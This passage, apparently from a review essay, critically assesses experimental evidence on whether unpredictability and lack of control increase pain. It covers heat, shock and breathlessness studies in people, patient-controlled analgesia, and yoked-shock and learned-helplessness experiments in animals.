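Some experiments do find that uncertainty increases pain. Yoshida and colleagues (2013), whose study is part of the meta-analysis, found this in 17 people who received heat of uncertain strength. According to Peng and colleagues, the increase was related to activity in the periaqueductal grey, a brainstem region that can dampen or amplify pain, while people waited for the heat.

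The brain activity makes the result more plausible, but it is not evidence that uncertainty always increases pain. Habermann and Büchel also found more activity in this region when people did not know how strong the heat would be, yet those people rated strong heat as slightly milder. A larger study in the meta-analysis, by Quelhas Martins and colleagues in 2015, reported that unpredictability reduced pain in 76 people. They attributed the reduction to stress.

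When effects vary this much, we would expect a few small studies to find a clear increase and others a clear decrease. Yoshida's result may be correct for that kind of heat and those participants, but it is not a good reason to set aside the average of 73 groups, especially since the meta-analysis already includes that result.

### Unpredictable breathlessness

In *The Impact of Unpredictability on Dyspnea Perception, Anxiety and Interoceptive Error Processing*, Tan, Van den Bergh and colleagues (2019) studied unpredictability using breathlessness instead of pain in 32 healthy people. Participants breathed through a mouthpiece, and about once a minute the researchers made it harder to breathe in for two breaths. In some 12-minute blocks, a loud tone came just before the difficult breaths. In others, the tones and the difficult breaths were unrelated.

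After each block, participants rated how intense and how unpleasant their breathlessness had been. They rated unpredictable breathlessness as slightly more unpleasant (by 0.18 standard deviations) but not significantly more intense. We would expect this if people disliked the unpredictability itself, since the difficult breaths were equally hard in both conditions and seem to have felt equally intense.

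The evidence is fragile, though. Tan and colleagues compared five ratings, and the difference in unpleasantness would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for five tests. Anxiety was higher in the unpredictable condition only among people who experienced that condition first, and the researchers found this by exploring the data afterwards.

Even if the difference is real, it has other possible causes. A person who hears a tone can prepare for the difficult breaths, perhaps by breathing out and taking the next breath slowly. Participants also rated each whole block at its end, so their ratings of the breathlessness may have included the discomfort of waiting. If so, the result would agree with the guessing game, in which uncertainty made the time between shocks more stressful.

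### Patients and more serious pain

The meta-analysis has the least evidence on unpleasantness, where a dislike of uncertainty should show most clearly. Only 17 of its 188 comparisons, from 12 groups, concern unpleasantness, and the rest concern intensity.

There is also almost no evidence about patients. Pavy and colleagues found only one usable study of people with chronic pain, so they restricted their analysis to healthy volunteers, whose average age was about 24. In the chronic pain study, people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, could find unpredictable pain more intense than predictable pain. Three other studies of patients did not report enough data to calculate an effect.

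Laboratory pain is also fairly harmless. Volunteers know that the experimenter has limited the strength of the stimulus and that the pain will soon end. A person with chronic pain may not know whether an attack will last an hour or a week, or whether it means the illness is getting worse. Pain outside the laboratory can also interfere with work and other plans. Uncertainty might increase pain only when this much is at stake, and ethical limits make that difficult to test.

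*A narrative review of the literature on illness uncertainty* describes studies in which people with chronic pain who were more uncertain about their illness tended to have more intense and disruptive pain. But the pain may cause the uncertainty, since severe pain that doctors cannot explain gives people reason to be uncertain. Not knowing the diagnosis can also delay effective treatment, so these patients have good reason to want certainty even if they do not mind uncertainty for its own sake.

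## Control over painful heat

When people have no control over painful heat or shocks, they often feel more helpless or their brains respond differently, but the effect on the pain they report is much less consistent. These findings come from experiments in which volunteers receive painful stimuli both with and without a way to influence them. Researchers usually cite such experiments to support the common claim that pain hurts more when people can do nothing about it.

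### Control that people only believed they had

Salomons, Johnstone and colleagues used an illusion to change whether people believed they had control over heat, while keeping the heat the same (*Perceived controllability modulates the neural response to pain*, 2004). *Individual Differences in the Effects of Perceived Controllability on Pain Perception* (Salomons, Johnstone and colleagues, 2007) describes the full design and analyses the pain ratings. Sixteen people lay in a brain scanner with a heating device on one forearm and a joystick in the other hand. The researchers had set the temperature to a level that each person rated 8 out of 10 for pain. The heat lasted either five seconds, which was painful, or two seconds, which was not.

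Before each pulse of heat, the colour of a diamond on the screen showed people whether they had control. If they did, they could supposedly shorten the heat to two seconds by moving the joystick in the right direction, within a time limit based on their earlier reactions. If they did not, they still had to move the joystick but knew it would make no difference. But the researchers had decided in advance to give four long and four short pulses in each condition. They changed the order only when someone reacted unusually fast or slowly, to keep the illusion believable. Most people said afterwards that they had strongly believed they had control.

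The researchers also tried to keep uncertainty equal with and without control. They told people that the share of long pulses without control would match their own record with control. Some difference remained, because someone who had just moved the joystick quickly could guess that the pulse would be short.

When people thought they had control, painful heat caused less activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, the insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex, the three areas that brain scans most consistently link with pain. But they rated the pain almost the same, at 7.20 out of 10 with supposed control and 7.19 without it, so the weaker brain response doesn't show that control reduced pain. Parts of the cingulate cortex and insula also respond to unexpected events that may require action. Activity there may have been lower because people who thought they had control felt less need to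 be on guard.

The average could hide opposite effects in different people. Salomons and colleagues found that people who rated the uncontrollable heat as more painful showed a larger increase in activity in the front part of the cingulate cortex. People with more activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex while waiting for uncontrollable heat tended to rate it as less painful, perhaps because they were preparing themselves emotionally. Together, activity in the two regions predicted 64% of the variation in how control affected people's ratings.

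That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose these regions for their correlation with the ratings and then used them to predict the same 16 people's ratings. Some of the variation between people may also be chance. Each person received only eight pulses per condition, so someone whose ratings vary from pulse to pulse will often seem to be helped or harmed by control even if it has no effect on them. To show that these differences are real, the researchers would have to test the same people again and find that control affected them the same way.

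Illusory control might also fail to reduce pain because half the pulses in the controllable condition were long, and each of these was a sign to the person that they had failed to shorten it. Disappointment at failing may have offset any relief from feeling in control.

### Stopping the shocks

Other experiments give people real control over when the pain ends. In 2006, Wiech's group compared shocks that people controlled with physically identical shocks that they did not, and people reported less pain and less anxiety when they had control. Wiech, Edwards and colleagues (2014) followed up this experiment in *Dissociable Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Modulation of Pain and Anxiety*.

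Control was also associated with more activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, whereas Salomons and colleagues found less. The two teams may have observed different parts of this region, but their opposite results are another reason not to treat brain activity as a measure of pain.

In the 2014 experiment, 12 participants received series of moderately painful shocks to the hand, two per second. In some runs, they could stop each series by pressing a button. In the others, the computer stopped each series, using the same numbers of shocks they had chosen in an earlier run but in a different order so that they would not notice. They had to press a button after these series too, so both kinds of run involved a movement. After each series, they rated their pain and how threatened and helpless they felt, from 0 to 100.

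| Rating | Average reduction with control |
|---|---|
| Helplessness | 49.5 points |
| Threat | 32.9 points |
| Pain | 1.4 points |

The reduction in pain was not statistically significant. Half the participants reported less pain when they had control, and half reported more. The participants whose helplessness fell most did not report the largest reduction in pain, although 12 people are too few to rule out such a link.

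The large reductions in helplessness and threat are closer to what we would expect if lack of control were unpleasant in itself. But people who have just learned that they cannot stop the shocks have to say they feel helpless if they understand the question, so the helplessness rating partly measures whether they followed the instructions. The threat rating is more informative, but participants did not know that the computer was copying their own choices, so the rating could reflect fear that an uncontrollable series would last much longer than they would have allowed.

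### Unpleasantness and suffering

In another experiment, researchers randomly assigned 64 healthy men to controllable or uncontrollable shocks. The men without control rated the shocks as more unpleasant by 1.03 standard deviations and more intense by 0.58. We would expect the larger effect on unpleasantness if people dislike lack of control for itself. The men without control also felt much more helpless, and once the researchers adjusted for helplessness, control no longer had a direct effect on pain intensity.

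This is some of the best evidence that lack of control makes pain worse. But the adjustment does not prove that helplessness caused the extra pain, because shocks that hurt more may also make people feel more helpless. The men without control might also have feared that the shocks would get worse or last longer, even if they did not mind the lack of control as such.

Other studies suggest that control affects how people feel about pain. Wiech and colleagues cite an experiment in which apparent control over whether a painful stimulus came made the pain bother people less. Magnetic stimulation of the left prefrontal cortex interfered with this benefit, but not with changes in how intense the pain felt. The review *The role of expectations, control and reward in the development of pain* cites a study in which control reduced the suffering people associated with pain.

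Real control can also reduce pain for a practical reason, even when the number of shocks is the same. Suppose each shock hurts 6 units in a minute when the skin is sensitive and 4 units in a minute when it is not. Someone with a stop button might take 10 shocks in the sensitive minute and 20 in the other, while someone without control gets the same numbers in the opposite order:

With control: 10 × 6 + 20 × 4 = 140

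Without control: 20 × 6 + 10 × 4 = 160

If two people both get 30 shocks, the one with control suffers less because they can stop the shocks when they hurt most. Participants in the experiment by Salomons and colleagues did not have this advantage, because nobody could really stop the heat, and the experiment found no average difference in pain. If this practical advantage matters, studies with real control should find larger benefits than studies with an illusion of control.

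### Why control might increase pain

Results from other studies are just as mixed. Habermann and Büchel cite six studies in which people with more control tended to report less pain, three that found no effect and two in which control increased pain. This count is not systematic and ignores each study's size and reliability, but it shows that the pilot study's average effect of almost zero was not unusual.

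Theories also predict effects in both directions. One theory is that losing control makes the whole situation more unpleasant, which raises pain ratings. Another is that pain exists to make an animal protect its body, so it is most useful when the animal can do something about it, such as moving away from a fire. On this theory, control should make pain stronger.

If the second theory is right, people could feel more pain when they have control and still strongly prefer to have it, perhaps because it lets them end the pain sooner. Pain ratings would therefore not show whether people dislike control or value it for itself.

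A person's beliefs may also matter. Wiech and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people could choose how to cope with pain and others could not. Choice reduced pain only in those who were already confident that they could manage it. Having to choose may be an extra burden for people without that confidence, especially if they expect to choose badly.

### What else changes with control

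Habermann, Strube and Büchel (2025), in *How control modulates pain*, find a trend towards less pain when it is controllable, but with large differences between studies. They think these differences probably reflect the several things researchers mean by "control", and they propose classifying studies by the aspect of control involved. A person might control when the heat starts, how long it lasts, how strong it is or which part of the body it touches. They might also control a treatment for the pain instead of its cause.

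Each kind of control usually makes a different feature of the heat predictable. Someone who starts the heat by pressing a button knows when it will begin. Someone who can stop it knows when it will end, but may still not know how strong it will be. Someone who picks the strength knows how strong it will be, but not necessarily when it will start. To separate control from predictability, an experimenter therefore has to give the person without control the same information about the heat that control would provide.

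Many experiments have instead compared people who choose what happens with people who neither choose nor know what is coming. Any difference in pain may then be due entirely to knowing what is coming rather than to control. Unpredictability raises pain ratings in some studies and lowers them in others, so it could make control seem either to reduce pain or to increase it.

Habermann and colleagues also warn that attention and movement could affect how much pain people feel. A person who has to make a decision may think less about the pain, or may watch it more closely to judge when to act. The brain also dampens sensations caused by a person's own movements, which is partly why people find it hard to tickle themselves.

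In an experiment with 25 people, pain felt less intense and less unpleasant when participants produced it by squeezing with their own hand than when it was produced from outside. Painless pressure also felt less intense when they produced it themselves, though no less unpleasant. Part of the reduction in pain may therefore reflect the ordinary dampening of self-produced touch rather than a dislike of lacking control. Salomons and Wiech reduced this problem by having people make similar movements in both conditions.

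### Choosing the strength of the heat

Habermann and Büchel's heat experiment separated control from predictability. Each person had six runs of 15 heat pulses, two runs in each of three conditions. In the first condition, people chose before each pulse whether it would be weak, medium or strong. In the second, the computer chose the strength and announced it. In the third, the computer chose the strength without telling them.

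The screen showed three circles whose sizes represented the three strengths of heat. To choose a strength, people pressed the button that matched the colour of the circle they wanted. When they had no choice, all three circles were the same colour and people pressed the matching button, so they still had to look and respond. A few seconds later, they felt heat for four seconds and then rated the pain from 0 to 100. People who chose a strength always received it, so there was no deception.

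People had to take each strength of heat five times in every run, so they could choose the order but could not avoid strong heat. This gave control some practical value, but not much. In the first two conditions, the screen showed how many of each strength were left. People tended to choose strong heat early in the run and weak heat late, which suggests that they used their control to spend less time dreading the strong heat, like the people who chose a stronger shock now over a weaker one later.

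The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with 54 people outside a scanner and then with 59 people inside one. The table shows the average ratings of chosen heat alongside those of announced and unannounced heat.

| Group and heat | Chosen | Announced | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, weak | 9.8 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| First group, strong | 74.6 | 73.5 | 73.9 |
| Scanned group, weak | 9.4 | 12.2 | 18.5 |
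| Scanned group, strong | 68.7 | 67.2 | 65.6 |

The difference between the first two columns of ratings shows what control adds to predictability. In the scanned group, people rated weak heat 2.8 points less painful when they chose it than when it was announced, but strong heat 1.5 points more painful. Researchers who compared chosen heat only with unannounced heat would have attributed the full 9.1-point drop for weak heat to control, although 6.3 points of it appeared when people knew what was coming but did not choose it.

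People rated strong heat as more painful when they chose it, which counts against the idea that lack of control makes pain worse in general. If it did, people should have rated both weak and strong heat as less painful when they chose it. But the increase was small, and the researchers tested whether control changed the gap between the ratings for weak and strong heat, not whether it changed either rating.

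### How reliable the effect of choosing is

The researchers measured how steeply pain ratings rose with the strength of the heat, expressed as a target rating of 30 for weak heat and 70 for strong heat. In the scanned group, ratings rose by 0.08 points more per point of strength (95% interval 0.02 to 0.14) when people chose the heat than when the computer announced it. Over the 40 points between weak and strong heat, this widens the gap between their ratings by 3.2 points, and probably by between 0.8 and 5.6 points.

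The first group gave no clear result. The estimate was 0.02, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.07, which corresponds to a change in the gap of between −1.6 and 2.8 points. The two groups' intervals overlap, so their results are compatible, but the first group's result does not independently confirm that control has an effect beyond that of predictability.

The order of the pulses is one likely reason for the weaker result. In the first group, people tended to take strong heat first when they could choose, but the computer chose the order at random when they had no control. Strong heat therefore came at different times in the two conditions, and skin can become more or less sensitive during a run. For the scanned group, the researchers made the computer's order resemble people's choices, and for the last 25 people they reused orders that people in the first group had chosen.

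This correction was sensible, but the researchers made it after seeing the first group's results. The two groups combined, 113 people in all, showed the same effects as the scanned group. But the combined analysis includes the scanned group, so it cannot count as a second confirmation.

### A more precise expectation

Habermann and Büchel think that control makes people's expectations more precise. Someone who chooses strong heat and someone who is told it is coming both expect it, but the one who chooses may have a more precise idea of how it will feel. If so, that person's ratings of the same heat should vary less. In the scanned group, the standard deviation of each person's ratings averaged 9.7 points for chosen heat, 10.8 for announced heat and 14.3 for unannounced heat. The difference between chosen and announced heat was about one point, with an interval from 0.02 to 2.04, so it was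 only just distinguishable from zero.

Greater precision does not obviously explain why the average ratings changed. In the averaging model, a correct expectation equals the sensation, so changing the weight given to each does not change the felt pain.

The researchers' answer is that pain has limits. A stimulus below the pain threshold cannot hurt less than not at all. Suppose weak heat would be rated 5 on average, but an imprecise expectation makes the rating vary by 10 points either way. Half the time it would be 15, and half the time it would be −5, which the person has to report as 0:

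Imprecise expectation: (15 + 0) / 2 = 7.5

Precise expectation, varying by 3 points: (8 + 2) / 2 = 5

The more precise expectation therefore lowers the average rating of weak heat. It could raise the average rating of strong heat if the limit of what a person can tolerate cuts off the highest ratings when ratings vary a lot.

This fits the weak heat well, since people rated it close to zero. It fits the strong heat less well, because people rated that at about 68 on average, and few ratings should come near the top of the scale if each person's ratings vary by only 10 or 12 points. The increase was also smaller for strong heat than for weak heat, so it may be partly chance.

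To test their explanation, Habermann and Büchel compared two models of the ratings. In one, control could change only the level of pain that people expected, and in the other, only the precision of that expectation. The second model fitted the ratings better, which favours precision over level as the explanation but doesn't show why control would make expectations more precise.

People who choose may still know more about the coming heat. Someone who chooses strong heat knows it is coming as soon as they decide, while someone without a choice has to wait for the announcement. People who choose could also plan several pulses ahead, while each announcement covered only one. Control may then affect pain only by making the heat even more predictable. An experimenter could test this by announcing the order of a whole run at the start.

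Brain scans of 55 people also fit the idea that control reduces uncertainty. Activity in the periaqueductal grey and in an area that helps to prepare movements was highest for unannounced heat, lower for announced heat and lowest for chosen heat. Activity in a front part of the cingulate cortex followed the opposite order. Habermann and Büchel suggest that people who know exactly what is coming have less need to monitor the heat and get ready to move. These results can be explained without a special brain mechanism for control. They also provide little evidence about whether people find a lack of control unpleasant, because participants rated how painful the heat was but not how much they liked each condition.

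### Winning and losing relief

Control over relief may work differently from control over pain. Habermann and Büchel compare their result with a 2023 experiment by Strube and colleagues, who found that people expected a different level of pain when they had agency over its treatment. If people expect a treatment to work better when they give it to themselves, that expectation alone could reduce their pain. In the averaging model, if expectation has a weight of 0.25, someone who expects a pain of 40 instead of 50 feels 2.5 points less pain at any heat level.

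The two findings may be compatible. Suppose the sensation indicates a pain of 60 but the person expects the treatment to reduce it to 40. A more precise expectation gets more weight, and the felt pain falls further:

Expectation has a weight of 0.25: 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 55

Expectation has a weight of 0.5: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 50

The person feels 5 points less pain even though they expect the same level. If they instead believe that a harmless cream will raise their pain to 80, the same change in weight increases the felt pain from 65 to 70. Habermann and Büchel suggest that control could strengthen the effects of both helpful and harmful treatments in this way. Researchers could separate the two accounts with a treatment that people expect to do nothing. More precise expectations should then make no difference to pain on average, but control should still reduce pain if it lowers the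 level people expect.

*Evidence for dopaminergic involvement in endogenous modulation of pain relief* (Desch and colleagues, 2023) reported that people rated heat as less intense after actively winning relief, and more intense after actively losing, than after a passive condition. The effects were small, at 0.16 standard deviations for winning and 0.27 for losing, in a session with 28 people who had taken no active drug.

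In an earlier experiment of this kind, people could win relief from the heat by playing a wheel of fortune. Players may feel in control of such a game even though they cannot influence the result. Those who lost felt worse than people who had played no active part. If playing does make people feel in control, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that control generally makes pain more bearable. But the pleasure of winning and the disappointment of losing could explain the ratings without any change in control.

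This may help explain why illusory control had no average effect in the experiment by Salomons and colleagues. A person who tries to shorten the heat and fails has lost in much the same sense. Control may make good outcomes feel better and bad ones feel worse, so its average effect would depend on how often people succeed.

### Control in daily life and in hospital

Laboratory pain ends within seconds or minutes, so control may matter more to people who live with pain. In *Stress Characteristics and Their Associations With Pain Intensity*, Ghoussoub, Gagnon‐Mailhot and colleagues (2026) followed 181 people with chronic low back pain. Three times a day for a week, participants rated their current pain and stress. They also rated how much control they had over the stressful situations they faced, and how unpredictable, new and personally threatening those situations were.

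When a person felt one point less control than usual on a ten-point scale, their pain was on average 0.04 points higher out of 10. Even a change from complete control to none would go with an increase of only 0.4 points. People who generally felt one point less control than others had 0.128 points more pain. Of the four features of stressful situations, the researchers linked only lack of control and novelty to pain intensity. Pain was slightly lower when the situations were newer than usual, and the researchers reported no link for unpredictability.

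The diary study avoids the laboratory's artificial setting but cannot show cause and effect. People in severe pain may be less able to deal with problems at work or at home, and so feel less in control of them. Participants also rated their control over stressful situations rather than over the pain itself, although the pain was probably one of those situations for some of them. Ghoussoub and colleagues describe the results about these features as exploratory because they wrote the questions for this study and had not validated them.

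An experiment could avoid this problem by changing how much control patients feel they have. Since people often overestimate their control, *The role of expectations, control and reward in the development of pain* suggests that researchers might use this illusion to help people with chronic pain. If an illusion of control reduced pain without changing treatment or activity, that result would be stronger evidence than the diaries. The illusion could still work by making patients expect less pain, so researchers would need to ask them how much pain they expected.

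Hospitals give many patients real control over their pain relief through patient-controlled analgesia. After surgery, for example, a patient can press a button to receive a dose of painkiller from a pump, within limits set by the staff. Comparing these patients with others who have to ask a nurse for each dose would not isolate the effect of control, because the groups differ in other ways. Patients with a button may take more of the drug or get it sooner, and they can take a dose just before something painful, such as getting out of bed.

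Expectation is another difference. *A Conceptual Framework for Understanding Patient Expectations in Individualised Anaesthesia and Analgesia* explains that patients' expectations can influence both their pain and their response to treatment. Patients who have just pressed the button know that relief is on its way, while those who have asked a nurse for the same dose may not know how long it will take. Patients with a button could therefore feel less pain because they have better treatment or better information, even if they place no value on control itself.

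A fairer trial would give a second patient the same doses at the same times as the first, and announce each dose as it starts. Both patients would then get the same amount of drug and much of the same information. But the doses would still arrive when the first patient needed them, which might not be when the second patient did. The stop button creates the same difficulty, because people with control can adjust what happens to suit how they feel at the time.

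## Animals given identical shocks with and without control

Animal experiments can match the shocks more closely than most experiments on people do. They use a yoked design, in which two animals get the same shocks at the same moments but only one can stop them. Much of the evidence on how control affects animals comes from this design.

### How a yoked experiment works

*Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit Is Critical for the Behavioral and Neurochemical Consequences of Uncontrollable Stress in the Male Rat* describes a typical procedure. The researchers put two rats in separate boxes, each with a wheel in the front wall. One rat can stop the shocks by turning its wheel, but its yoked partner's wheel has no effect. Both rats receive 100 shocks to the tail, on average 90 seconds apart. Each shock starts at the same moment for both rats and stops for both when the rat in control has turned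 its wheel far enough. A quarter turn is enough at first, and the requirement rises as the rat succeeds. If the rat doesn't meet the requirement within 30 seconds, the shock stops for both anyway.

Both rats therefore get the same number of shocks, with the same strength, length and timing. The rat with control can shorten a shock but cannot prevent it or tell when the next one will come. Researchers usually add a third rat that gets no shocks, to see whether the shocks harm even a rat that can stop them.

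### Stomach ulcers in monkeys and rats

An early experiment seemed to show that control is harmful. In *Avoidance Behavior and the Development of Duodenal Ulcers*, Brady, Porter and colleagues (1958) gave shocks to four pairs of monkeys. In each pair, an "executive" monkey could avoid the shocks by pressing a lever, while its yoked partner had no control over them. The executives developed ulcers and died, but their partners did not.

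The researchers had not assigned the monkeys at random. Maier and Seligman (1976) point out in *Learned Helplessness* that all eight monkeys started with a working lever, and the first four to press it became the executives. More emotional monkeys may start pressing sooner when shocked. If they are also more prone to ulcers, the executives would have had more ulcers even if control made no difference.

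Between 1968 and 1971, Jay Weiss repeated the experiment with rats and assigned them at random. This time the rats that could control the shocks had fewer and less severe stomach ulcers than their yoked partners. The yoked rats also lost more weight, drank less and defecated more, a common sign of fear in rats.

But Weiss found that control does not always protect the stomach. In one of his 1971 experiments, turning the wheel also brought a brief extra shock, and the rats in control then developed worse ulcers than their partners. In another, a tone after each successful response reduced ulcers. Weiss concluded that ulcers become more likely when an animal has to respond more often, and less likely when it gets clearer feedback that its responses have worked. This suggests a second explanation for Brady's result, because the executives had to keep pressing the lever and got little feedback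 that a press had worked.

### Dogs that stopped trying to escape

In 1967, Overmier and Seligman found that dogs often failed to escape shocks if they had earlier received shocks they could not escape. Seligman and Maier then used a yoked design to find out whether the earlier shocks themselves or the lack of control over them had caused this. They divided 24 dogs into three groups. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their nose. Each dog in the second group was paired with one in the first and got the same shocks, but had no control over them. Dogs in the third group got no shocks.

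The next day, the researchers put each dog in a box with a barrier across the middle. A light dimmed ten seconds before each shock, and the dog could avoid or end the shock by jumping over the barrier. The dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks jumped readily, as did the dogs that had received none. Six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped.

Between 1965 and 1969, researchers tested about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shocks. About two thirds of them failed to learn to escape, compared with about 5% of several hundred dogs that had not received such shocks. A dog that failed typically ran about for half a minute, then lay down and whined until the shock stopped. These dogs were physically able to jump the barrier. Some crossed it between shocks, and when the experimenter opened a door on the far side at the end of the session, they often leapt across to get out.

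Maier and Seligman called this learned helplessness. In their original theory, the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks, and expected this to continue. They therefore had less reason to try, and when a jump did end a shock, they had more trouble learning that the jump had caused it. About a third of the dogs that had received inescapable shocks escaped once after a few failures, but then went back to enduring the shocks.

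The theory also suggested ways to prevent and reverse helplessness. Dogs given ten trials of escape training before the inescapable shocks did not become helpless. The researchers also cured three helpless dogs by dragging them on a leash from one side of the box to the other, which ended the shock. The dogs began to respond on their own after 20, 35 and 50 crossings.

Researchers found similar effects in other species, including rats. Seligman and Beagley (1975), in *Learned helplessness in the rat*, reported that rats previously given inescapable shock failed to escape new shocks when escape took three bar presses, but not when it took fewer. Other rats that had learned to escape did not become passive, but their yoked partners, which received the same shocks without control over them, did.

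These experiments tested what animals did later, not how much they disliked having no control. Glass and Singer came closer to measuring dislike in an experiment with people. They made students listen to a loud mixture of voices and office machines. Students who could turn off the noise found it less irritating than yoked students did, and were better at proofreading. Other students had a button that would supposedly stop the noise, but were asked not to use it. None of them pressed it, yet they did as well as the students with real control. Believing that they had control evidently helped them. But these students also had less to fear, because they thought they could stop the noise if it became unbearable.

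### The reversal of the theory

Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, reconsidered their theory in light of later brain research. They now hold that passivity is an unlearned response to prolonged shock, and that learning they have control prevents animals from becoming passive.

After one session of inescapable shock, dogs were helpless a day later but normal after two days. This had been hard to explain with the old theory, because if the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered, they should not have forgotten it so quickly. The 1976 review reported that rats stayed helpless for at least a week, but Maier, Coon and colleagues later found in *The time course of learned helplessness, inactivity, and nociceptive deficits in rats* that the helplessness disappeared within 48 hours.

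Baratta and colleagues describe the brain circuit behind the new theory. Its main parts are the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, and the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies near the front of the brain. The circuit works as follows:

1. Shock excites cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus that release serotonin, a chemical messenger. The signals that excite them are equally strong whether or not the rat has control.
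2. The serotonin increases fear and inhibits escape. It also leaves the cells oversensitive for a few days, which explains why the passivity fades.
3. If turning the wheel ends the shock, a loop that includes the medial prefrontal cortex detects this connection.
4. The prefrontal cortex then activates inhibitory cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, which quieten the serotonin cells.

Damage to the dorsal raphe nucleus prevents the later passivity. Activating its serotonin cells with a drug produces the passivity without any shock. The strongest evidence for the rest of the circuit comes from experiments in which researchers used drugs to silence or activate the prefrontal cortex while male rats received the shocks:

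| Shocks | Prefrontal cortex | Response of serotonin cells | Later escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapable | Normal | Weak | Normal |
| Inescapable | Normal | Strong | Poor |
| Escapable | Silenced | Strong | Poor |
| Inescapable | Activated | Weak | Good |

Rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex turned the wheel to stop the shocks as well as other rats did, but having control no longer protected them. Activating the prefrontal cortex protected rats that had no control. The protection therefore depends on brain activity during the shocks, not simply on whether the rat can stop them.

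Control can also protect rats from later stress. Rats that had been able to control shocks showed fewer ill effects when another rat defeated them a week later, even though the defeat happened on a different floor of the building with different experimenters. Activating the prefrontal cortex during inescapable shock gave rats similar protection against later inescapable shock, but activating it without shock did not.

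Recent research has extended this work to people. *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas* reports weaker brain responses to controllable stressors. The review *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* links perceived control to two parts of the prefrontal cortex and to the median raphe nucleus, another source of serotonin. It also notes that antidepressants that act on serotonin can reverse passivity in animals. These drugs generally raise serotonin levels, so serotonin's effect must depend on where and how it acts.

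### Whether lack of control is a separate harm

The new theory weakens the case that lack of control is aversive in itself. Suppose that shocks cause 10 units of later disturbance in rats that can't control them and none in rats that can. In the old theory, all 10 units come from learning that nothing works. In the new theory, the shocks cause all 10 and detecting control removes them, so lack of control isn't a further source of disturbance.

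Both theories predict the same difference in the rats' behaviour, so the brain experiments are more useful for telling them apart. Silencing the prefrontal cortex removed the protection from the rats that had control but made no difference to the yoked rats. If the prefrontal cortex produced the harm by detecting a lack of control, silencing it should have helped the yoked rats. Another part of the brain could still detect lack of control, but these experiments give no sign of it.

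Several common signs of stress also don't depend on control. According to Baratta and colleagues, escapable and inescapable shocks raise stress hormones equally and have the same effect on heart rate and other automatic functions. Both also reduce how far rats run on a wheel each day and their preference for sugar water, which researchers often use to measure pleasure. If uncontrollable shocks were simply more unpleasant, we would expect at least some of these measures to differ.

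Female rats learn to turn the wheel as well as males do, but control does not protect them. Afterwards they are as fearful and as poor at escaping as their yoked partners. They seem to turn the wheel mainly out of habit, using a brain system that does not track whether an action causes a result. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, control protected them too. *Coping with stress produces differential systemic and brain corticosterone patterns in female rats* also describes the protection as dependent on sex.

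Some evidence still supports the old theory that animals learn to be helpless, and *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* argues that there is not yet enough evidence to reject it. The 1976 review describes pigeons that received food whatever they did and were later slower to learn to press a pedal for food. A natural reaction to prolonged pain cannot explain this, because the pigeons were given food rather than shocks. They may have learned that food did not depend on their behaviour, or merely learned to stand by the food hopper. Even if they learned that they had no control, this would show only that animals can detect a lack of control, not that they dislike it.

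An experiment with monkeys comes closer to showing that animals dislike the lack of control itself. In 1969, Stroebel trained rhesus monkeys to press a lever that cooled their overheated chamber and controlled loud noise, annoying light and mild shocks. He then moved the lever out of reach but left it in sight, and stopped exposing the monkeys to these stressors. At first they tried frantically to press the lever. Later they became listless, their daily rhythms broke down, and some pulled out their hair or spent hours catching imaginary insects. Because the monkeys could not know that the stressors had ended, they may have been distressed by fear of them rather than by the loss of control.

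### When the shocks suit one animal better

In 1964, Russell Church pointed out that yoking can produce a difference between groups even if control has no effect, because the animal in control determines the length of each shock and animals differ in how sensitive they are.

Suppose half the rats are sensitive and suffer 3 units of harm per second of shock, while the other half are hardy and suffer 1. Sensitive rats stop the shock after one second and hardy rats after three. With random pairing, the average harm is

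In control: (1 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 2 = 3

Yoked: (1 × 3 + 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 4 = 4

Both groups receive an average of two seconds of shock, but the yoked rats suffer a third more harm, because some sensitive rats have hardy partners that let the shock continue. Assigning the rats at random does not solve this. The same can happen with people. In a 1971 experiment by Hokanson and colleagues, people could take breaks from shocks whenever they liked, and yoked participants got breaks at the same times. The yoked participants had higher blood pressure, but this may be because their breaks came when they needed them less.

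Maier and Seligman replied in 1976 that Church's criticism did not apply to helplessness experiments, because the yoked animals were the experimental group and the others were the controls. That is a weak reply, since renaming the groups does not change the arithmetic. A better answer is that the bias should seriously harm only the yoked animals with badly matched partners, a quarter of them in the example, so it is hard to see how it could explain why six of eight yoked dogs never escaped.

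The brain experiments are stronger evidence against the idea that rats with control were protected because their shocks better matched their sensitivity. Rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex still turned the wheel normally, so the sensitive ones could still have ended the shocks sooner, but these rats lost the protection.

### Knowing when the shock will end

As in the heat experiments, control also gives the animal information. A rat that has learned to stop the shock can tell from its own movement that the shock is about to end, but its yoked partner cannot. Weiss's finding that a tone after each response reduced ulcers suggests this information matters.

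Experimenters can give the yoked rat similar information by adding a signal when its partner ends the shock. In 1984, Mineka, Cook and Miller found that yoked rats given this signal became no more afraid than rats that could end the shock themselves. This supports the idea that control reduces fear largely by letting the animal know when it is safe, much as the absence of a warning does.

But information does not seem to explain all the benefits of control. In 2008, John Christianson and colleagues gave yoked rats a light after each inescapable shock, and the light protected them from some of the later effects. Damage to the sensory insula, a region that processes bodily and other sensations, removed the benefit of the light but not that of control. Control and safety signals such as the light therefore seem to protect rats at least partly through different brain systems.

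### Less pain after inescapable shock

In 1979, Jackson, Maier and Coon found that a brief shock made rats less sensitive to pain if they had received inescapable shocks a day earlier. Rats that had been able to escape the same earlier shocks did not show this lasting effect. If pain hurts more without control, we might instead expect inescapable shock to make rats more sensitive to pain.

The researchers tested pain after the shocks, so the result does not show that the inescapable shocks themselves hurt less. Later experiments found that a drug that blocks the body's opioids could prevent the effect. Fear can trigger the release of these natural painkillers, so the yoked rats may have felt less pain because they were more afraid, and the result does not show that they were better off.

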